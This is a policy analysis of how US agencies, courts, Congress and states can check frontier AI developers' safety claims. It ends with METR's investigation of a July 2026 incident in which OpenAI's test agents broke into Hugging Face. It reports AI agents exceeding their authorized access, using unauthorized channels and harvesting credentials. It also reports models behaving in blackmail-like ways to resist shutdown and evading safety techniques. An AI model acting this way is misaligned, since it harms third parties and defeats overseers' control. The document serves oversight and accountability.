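Publishing the threshold would create a different problem. If a model became covered by solving 60 of 100 tasks, a developer in a hurry might make sure its model solved only 59. Keeping the threshold from the public only partly prevents this, because the order lets agencies share their assessments with developers.

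Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is a harder question. A published list would show criminals which accounts are worth stealing and show competitors who a developer's customers are. But nobody can check for favoritism without knowing who was chosen. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would reveal much less than publishing the names.

Withholding all seven pages of the framework is harder to justify. In its letter, the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not release any of the text. Some passages may well deserve protection, but a document on how developers submit a model presumably also contains ordinary procedure, such as whom to contact and how long each step takes.

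### What disclosure would allow

Protect Democracy has asked for the procedures, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for access, but not for the benchmark or the threshold. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) points out that the order classifies only the benchmarking, not the framework.

The companies that took part know the rules, so the secrecy mainly affects everyone else. Congress can't judge a program whose terms it hasn't seen, and a company that was refused early access can't find out why. Smaller developers are also at a disadvantage. According to Stan, the White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework. Deana El-Mallawany, the nonprofit's lead counsel, told Marcus that regulating in secret is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

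In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. Because the framework is unpublished, outside safety researchers can't tell whether the government's review covers that kind of behavior. They may duplicate the government's tests or wrongly assume that it is testing for a danger that nobody is checking.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a compromise that would keep the benchmark classified. Its author, Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch errors.

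Such errors are easy to make. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and the threshold is 50. A model that solves 55 percent of tasks on average would score below 50 about 13 percent of the time by chance. The choice of prompt can also affect the score, as it did when CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics. An independent assessor could insist on more tasks, repeated runs and several prompts.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers as assessors. These are nonprofit organizations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, that work under long-term government contracts. They already have secure facilities and relevant expertise, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources but considers the burden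 manageable.

The second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on an organization's function. For example, a criterion might be that the organization runs a large water system and has staff who can repair its software. A utility could then see whether it qualifies, and an auditor could check the government's choices against the criteria.

The criteria would be a real gain and would reveal nothing about the benchmark. The research centers are a weaker safeguard. They are independent of developers but not of the Defense Department, which funds much of their work and also contains the NSA. They might find and report a technical mistake, but they would be badly placed to resist officials who wanted a particular answer. Their reports would presumably be classified too, so customers would still have no report they could use to check a developer's claims about its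 model.

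## Consumer protection and securities law

A developer that advertises a model as safe has to tell the truth, even if the government keeps its testing rules secret and the developer keeps its test results private. This duty comes from laws much older than modern AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects customers by enforcing a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Securities law protects people who buy a company's shares, and both those investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce it.

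The United States has no general federal privacy law, so since the late 1990s the FTC has policed privacy by acting against companies that break their own privacy policies.

### The tests for deception and unfairness

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- A company makes a statement, or leaves out a fact, in a way that is likely to mislead consumers.
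- Consumers who draw the wrong conclusion are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The statement or omission is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A developer that advertised "our filter blocks 99 percent of weapons requests" without measuring the rate would break this rule even if the figure later proved right. This rule is probably the most useful part of consumer law for checking safety claims, because the FTC can demand to see the evidence.

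In December 2024, the FTC accused the facial recognition company IntelliVision of lacking adequate evidence for its claim that its software was free of gender and racial bias. IntelliVision had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people. The company settled.

Congress wrote a separate test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994, and it doesn't require the company to have said anything false. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

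The injured people don't have to be the company's customers. In cases against sellers of phone-monitoring apps that stalkers used, the FTC counted the harm to the people under surveillance. The agency could try the same argument against a developer whose model helps criminals attack strangers. But a general-purpose model has millions of harmless users, so its developer would have a much stronger argument than the seller of a stalking app that the product's benefits outweigh the harm.

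### A specific promise and a vague one

*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who told Axios that "safety remains a top priority." A developer that advertised that "our weapons filter checks every request on every product" would be making a more specific claim.

| Question | The promise about the filter | "Safety remains a top priority" |
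|---|---|---|
| What would show that it is false? | One product running without the filter | Perhaps proof that the company had all but abandoned safety work |
| Would a reasonable customer rely on it? | Yes, it describes how the product works | Probably not, since most companies make similar statements |
| Would it affect a purchase? | Probably, if the buyer is a school or hospital | The FTC would struggle to show it |

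The FTC generally doesn't pursue puffery, meaning boasts that ordinary customers don't take literally. The phrase "a top priority" is also hard to prove false, because a company can have several. If OpenAI delayed a safety test to meet a launch date, it could still point to its safety staff and budget and say that safety was a top priority.

The wording matters much less in an unfairness case. If both developers leave the filter off the version they sell to businesses, a shop's chatbot could give a stranger usable instructions for a weapon. The people at risk couldn't avoid the injury. If the filter already exists and costs little to run, leaving it off has few benefits to outweigh the danger. The FTC could bring the same unfairness case against either developer, but it would have to prove that serious injury was likely, which is harder than proving that a filter was off.

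Some real promises fall between these two. Anthropic writes that its Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds that "map to required security and deployment mitigations." That is specific enough for someone with access to the company's records to check whether a model crossed a threshold and whether the matching safeguard was in place. But Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and revises it often. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on July 8. A company may change its promises for the future, but the FTC could still judge its past conduct by the version in force at the time.

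Strict enforcement could lead companies to promise less, because a developer's lawyers have reason to prefer vague safety claims. But customers give companies a reason to promise more. Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing safety, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). That would make it hard for the company to argue that its safety claims don't affect what people buy.

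### The 2026 investigation

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in summer 2026 and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face.

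On October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. A spokesperson confirmed them the next day and declined further comment, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each runs to more than 50 pages, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and they ask for documents on:

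- security incidents
- safeguarding practices
- marketing materials
- privacy policies

Investigators in a deception case have reason to request marketing materials and incident records together, because they need to know what a company told its customers and what its staff knew at the time. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order compliance. Neither GAO nor CAISI has a comparable general power over developers.

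The FTC also plans to ask outside organizations for information, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). An evaluator's files could hold evidence that the developer didn't select. But developers may share less with evaluators if they expect those files to reach a regulator.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

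OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC." Stanciuc notes that the first reports on the subpoenas included no statement from Anthropic. In its stock offering filing, made public on the day of the testimony demands, Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design.

*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety positions. Curi reads the focus on Anthropic as apparent confirmation of such a warning, but the evidence is thin because OpenAI received a document demand on the same day and executives at other companies also have to testify. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's other role and his public statements are a better reason to worry about politics. He co-chairs the White House's Super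 Intelligence Force, and he has accused AI companies of trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

The FTC does not appear to have accused either company of breaking the law. States have moved faster. Eight sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws on October 14, and a month later California sued over the July break-in.

### What the public would see

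Under the FTC Act, documents that a company hands over in response to a subpoena are exempt from public records requests. The agency can give them to congressional committees and, under confidentiality terms, to other law enforcement bodies. If a company petitions the FTC to narrow or cancel a subpoena, the petition normally becomes public, with the sensitive parts removed. If the FTC drops the case, the public may learn little or nothing about what it found.

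The public learns more when a company settles with the FTC. The agency usually publishes its complaint, which describes what it thinks the company did wrong, along with the proposed order and a short explanation. It then takes public comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final. But the company usually admits nothing, and the internal test results and emails behind the complaint generally stay confidential. The public would learn that the FTC considered a safety claim false but could not check the evidence.

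The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its usual way of winning refunds for customers. But a company that violates an FTC order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid no fine when it settled privacy charges in 2012, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement.

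An FTC order typically lasts 20 years and can require outside audits, which would give an evaluator a right of access that an AI developer couldn't withdraw. Facebook's 2012 order required an audit every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which Facebook hired and paid, found the company's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook knew during that period that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data. The public saw only a redacted version of the report. An order for AI audits would need to specify who picks the auditor and what tests to run.

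### False statements to investors

Anthropic's private investors already had some legal protection against fraud. When the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, it took on stricter liability for its registration statement, the document a company must file with the SEC before such a sale.

If the registration statement contains a materially false statement, or omits a material fact that it should have included, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses without proving that the company knew of the error. For other statements, such as a blog post or a remark on an earnings call, investors usually rely on an SEC rule called Rule 10b-5. They must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that leaving out a fact violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if the omission makes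 something the company did say misleading.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If an event may never happen, courts weigh both its probability and its size. A flaw with a 1 percent chance of costing a company $200 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion, which investors would very likely want to know about. A flaw that is certain to expose 5,000 members of the public to harassment might not be material if it would cost the same company only $2 million.

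*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the filing for containing little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover them. Securities law wasn't written for that purpose, so the complaint is an argument for a new law.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock sale, has 335 pages, and 93 of them list risk factors, by Ortutay's count. The rocket and AI company SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages in its own. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's risk factors include the end of humanity*, describe many of the passages about safety. They vary a great deal in how specific they are:

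| Subject | Anthropic's disclosure | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during tests | Four models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems | Specific event |
| Resisting shutdown | AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail | Event in general terms |
| Measuring alignment | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so the company's ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Trend without figures |
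| Speed | Capabilities may advance faster than the company can build and test safety measures | Warning |
| Autonomy | AI systems could take harmful actions "at scale without human intervention" | Warning |
| Misuse | The business would suffer if safeguards failed and bad actors caused damage | Warning |
| Insurance | The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe | Warning |

In one break-in, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

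Companies have a legal reason to report such events. The federal appeals court that covers California has ruled, in cases against Google's parent company and Facebook, that warning investors something might happen can mislead them if it already has. Anthropic would have been open to the same complaint if it had written only that its models "could" enter outside systems.

Most of the other entries are almost impossible to disprove. "Our safeguards may fail" is true of any safeguard, and an investor can't learn from it how often Anthropic's do fail. Companies write this way because a broad warning offers some protection in a later lawsuit. Opinions are also hard to challenge. Anthropic wrote, "We believe that frontier AI companies must invest in safety and alignment," and an investor would have to show that the company didn't sincerely believe this or hid facts that undercut it.

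Commentators disagree about how candid the filing is. Mills calls it unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot," mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Both descriptions fit, because the filing mentions catastrophe openly but hardly quantifies it. The State of AI, a news site, argues that warnings that used to be good marketing now carry legal liability. But companies are mainly liable for understating risks, so listing many dangers is still the cautious choice.

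Nobody at the SEC tested a model, and the cover of the filing carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus." Investors who suspect a false statement can't easily check it either. Under a 1995 law, they normally can't obtain a company's internal documents until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. Before then, they need good evidence from another source, perhaps a former employee or a published incident report.

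### Acting before the harm

Both laws often come into play only after a company has made a false claim or someone has been hurt, but the FTC can sometimes act earlier. It can act on a statement that is likely to mislead or a practice that is likely to injure, and it can ask a court to stop a company that is about to break the law. Walker reports that in September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI over its safety measures.

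Some duties also apply in advance. A company needs evidence before it advertises an objective claim, and it must file disclosures before it sells shares. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft in June 2026 and said the sale could follow once the agency finished its review. It therefore had to start deciding what to tell investors about its models' behavior months before the public could buy shares.

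But these duties apply when a company advertises or sells shares, not when it trains or releases a model. A developer that releases a dangerous model and says little about it may not deceive anyone. The FTC would then have to argue that the release was unfair, based on its likely injuries and benefits, and the model might already be in use.

Liability also deters companies too little when they could cause more damage than they can pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss would be $1 billion even if courts always held it fully liable. It would expect to save money by skipping a $2 billion safeguard that would have removed the risk.

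## Congress: inquiries and proposed laws

Congress could require AI developers to accept outside checks before they mislead or harm anyone, but as of December 2026 it had not passed such a law. For now, its members mostly have to ask for information, and agencies can be slow to provide it.

### What Congress can find out now

In an open inquiry that began in August, members of Congress are asking why CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, stopped publishing some of its safety reports. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) doesn't name the members or mention an answer.

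Representative Zoe Lofgren is the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which oversees the center's parent agency. On October 16 she told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter that his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, or produced any documents. She demanded answers by November 6 and sent a similar letter to the Energy Department. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) doesn't mention AI and lists only the energy and environment subcommittees as related. Many of the requests probably concern other subjects, but by her account any about AI have also gone without a formal reply.

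Lofgren can't compel a reply, because Republicans hold the majority on the Science Committee. A House committee issues a subpoena by majority vote, or through its chair if the committee has delegated that power. A 1928 law gives small groups of members a right to request agency information even when they are in the minority, but it covers only two other committees.

A subpoena is legally binding, but enforcing one against an agency is slow. The House can vote to hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department, which is part of the same administration, decides whether to prosecute. The House can also sue. Its Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

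Subpoenas should work better against developers than against the executive branch, because developers can't claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential. A committee can also publish much of what it receives, whereas the Federal Trade Commission must keep most subpoenaed documents confidential. But a subpoena can compel only testimony and existing records. If a developer never measured how often its weapons filter fails, the committee would still need someone to test it.

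Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas. The new majority on the Science Committee could issue subpoenas to follow up on Lofgren's unanswered letters. Every bill that has not become law lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors of the AI bills will have to reintroduce them.

### The three main proposals

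Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three proposals, in the House on July 23, 2026. Trahan has since revised it. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors have circulated for comment.

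All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe these differences:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who checks the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
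| Main condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, if the model is unacceptably dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The FRONTIER Act would let regulators block a model's release, while the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval first. This difference matters when the regulator is short of staff. If officials needed three months to study a model, the developer could release it in the meantime under the FRONTIER Act unless they stepped in, but would have to wait under the MONITOR Act. A slow review could therefore let a dangerous model out under the FRONTIER Act or delay a harmless one under the MONITOR Act.

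### What developers would have to disclose

The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives the most detail on disclosure. Developers would report critical safety incidents to an under secretary of commerce, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too. The bill would reach further than Executive Order 14409's voluntary framework, which concerns access before release.

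Under *The FRONTIER Act*, only "very large" developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private evaluator with a federal license. The evaluator would see unredacted material and assess whether the developer's policies and precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the assessment would cover the developer's governance and risk monitoring as well as its written safety framework, so a verifier could ask for evidence that a safeguard was in operation.

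The public would see much less. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), a summary of the July bill, the Freedom of Information Act would not apply to assessment reports and supporting material that the under secretary receives. But GAO could probably read the agency's copies and compare a developer's public claims with the verifier's findings.

Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day. The US attorney general or state attorneys general who had opted in could seek the penalties. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, or about $137 million a day, the maximum penalty for one violation would be less than 1 percent of daily revenue. Such a company would probably worry more about the government's power to suspend a model's development or deployment, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes.

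The SAFE AI Act would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would test models before companies deployed them, even internally. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. If a model broke into another company's servers, that company could have a claim against the developer even if it had never been a customer.

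### Limits on the pace of development

The most unusual part of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISSI require companies to set and obey limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" to development, such as computing power. CAISSI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

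A limit on capabilities would be hard to enforce without good tests. On CAISSI's scale, an increase of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, so a cap of 200 points every six months would let the odds roughly triple in that time. But a test that is too easy, like CAISSI's science questions, may not detect the improvement. A limit on computing power is easier to check against company records, but a better training method could make a model more capable without more of it.

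Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three proposals but criticize its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028. Developers would probably release several generations of models in the meantime.

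### Government or private evaluators

Schiff has argued for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. His reason, given in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), is that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves. Capitol Releases reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that supports private verification, prefers a competitive market of verifiers because AI moves faster than any law.

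A verifier that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient, but it could lose its federal license if the regulator finds out. Suppose each client is worth $10 million in future fees, and the verifier loses one client if it writes an honest but harsh report and all of them if it loses its license. A verifier with ten clients would lose $10 million by being honest and $100 million by being caught, so honesty is more profitable if the chance of getting caught is above 10 percent. With two clients, that chance has to be above 50 percent. Few companies develop frontier models, so most verifiers would have few large clients, and the regulator would need to check their work often.

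Government evaluators rely on Congress for funding rather than on fees from developers. CAISSI's present budget would cover at most about eight people for each of the five developers known to have testing agreements, so the SAFE AI Act would need much more funding to work as intended. The evaluators could also come under political pressure, as critics of CAISSI's move toward the White House already fear.

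### What states already require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The 2025 bills behind the California and New York laws shared a core requirement that developers publish documents explaining how they assess and reduce risks and how they secure their models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

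California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state's emergency services office of a critical safety incident within 15 days. If people face an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. The incident reports are confidential, but the office will publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027.

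SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This rule fits safety claims better than the FTC's test for deception, because the attorney general doesn't have to show that the statement would affect a customer's choice. But SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, so the attorney general would have to find evidence that the claim was false.

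New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial services department. The penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Without a federal law, California's decisions may shape practice elsewhere. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements SB 53 will affect AI governance nationally and abroad.

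### The dispute over state law

Congress can override state law, a power known as preemption. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to CSIS, the federal government has worried that overregulation would slow AI development.

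Obernolte and Trahan proposed a shorter preemption period in June 2026. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the preemption could have applied to all three state frontier AI laws.

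The case for a single federal law is that a developer usually releases one model for the whole country, so 50 sets of rules would multiply its paperwork. Obernolte opposed such a patchwork in his statement on the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The burden depends on how much the rules differ. A developer can fairly easily send the same incident report to three states, but it would struggle to build a different version of its model for each.

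Opponents fear that Congress would replace working state laws with something weaker. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft's definition of a critical safety incident left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, which the state laws include. The draft was broader in other ways, since it didn't require actual harm for an event to count as an incident and didn't limit catastrophic risk to harm from a single incident.

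Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but concluded that it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption. If preemption took effect immediately but the federal duties started 18 months later, developers could have no binding disclosure rules in between.

The first FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. It left child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing to the states, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The sponsors narrowed the override in July, which won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft.

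The proposal to override state AI laws still has supporters in the Senate. In September, negotiators there were working on a draft that included the override but would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The same week, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

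By December, none of the three main proposals preempted stronger state laws. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, wanted to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Leaving those laws in place removes the objection that defeated the earlier draft, but it also gives up what industry and many Republicans most wanted in return for federal rules.

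### Anthropic's proposals and the replies

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
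- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
- Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers, which could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.
- An evaluator that found such an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
- Some state AI laws would give way to the federal one.

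Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft's threshold is narrow. GAO got plans for a bomb from commercial chatbots, but a bomb is not one of the three listed sources of risk. The reporting deadline is also loose, because an evaluator that noticed a danger early in a two-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it.

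A defined threshold would make an order easier for a company to challenge than one issued under the export-control power that Commerce used against Anthropic's models in June, because the law would say what the government had to show. But the threshold could cover more kinds of risk and still be clear.

Anthropic said its leaked draft AI bill contained policies it had advocated publicly since June. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put the company on the defensive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised a revision after safety advocates objected.

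Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training before a model was finished. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so evaluators would have time to find faults that it could pass on. He opposes a general pause in AI development.

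David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to the December Axios article *AI leaders beg*. The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, for example by imposing costs that only they can afford. A $20 million yearly audit would cost 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. The suspicion is understandable because the leaders of several rival developers had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

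The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against a law that exempts small companies. The July FRONTIER Act would have required outside verification only from very large developers, so a start-up would have paid nothing for it. Capture could still happen, for example if an established company knew the regulator's staff or persuaded Congress to adopt a threshold as high as the one in Anthropic's October draft. Sacks and the safety advocates both have reason to worry about a company helping to write its own rules, though they criticize Anthropic from opposite sides.

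The administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. Voluntary rules have an advantage over an 18-month wait because they are quick to adopt and easy to change when the technology does. But ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep their promises.

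### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may be the first person outside senior management to know that a safety claim is false. For example, a developer might advertise that its weapons filter covers every product, while an engineer can see in the settings that the filter is off in the version sold to businesses. Whether the engineer tells anyone may depend on whether they could lose their job for it.

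Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, which leaves a gap in AI, where a company can do something dangerous that no law forbids. Securities law helps in some cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission can reward people whose information leads to large penalties, and its rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop staff from contacting it. But the information must point to a violation of securities law, such as a false statement to investors.

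The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of the gap in whistleblower protection. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. They could report it to their employer, regulators or Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court if the department took too long. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not waive these rights.

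Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. The June draft of the Great American AI Act included whistleblower protections taken from earlier bipartisan proposals, according to DLA Piper, but that draft has not become law either.

California's SB 53 already protects employees who report concerns if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer on the safety team could therefore tell the state attorney general about the missing filter. A salesperson who noticed the same thing would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

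A report from inside the company would also make a congressional subpoena more useful. With the engineer's help, a committee could demand the filter's settings for one product on one date, rather than having to request all records about safeguards and search through them.

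## An outside investigation: METR and the July 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to analyze the event, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood published a 91-page report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account.

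METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of access as well as the findings, so readers can see what a third-party evaluator managed to check when a developer gave it access.

### The terms

METR and OpenAI reached an agreement on July 29. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the data.

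OpenAI set the period the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13. The agreement also limited it to seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the last question, on whether the design of the test had contributed.

The agreement excluded several subjects that a customer or regulator would probably care about more:

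- whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern
- how it arose in training, and how to fix it
- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned its repairs

The dates also limited METR's investigation. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's own systems after July 13, but METR could investigate neither. Greenblatt (2026), in a short post with the same title as the report, adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's account before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

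Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators deep access. It provided about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. It also provided about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

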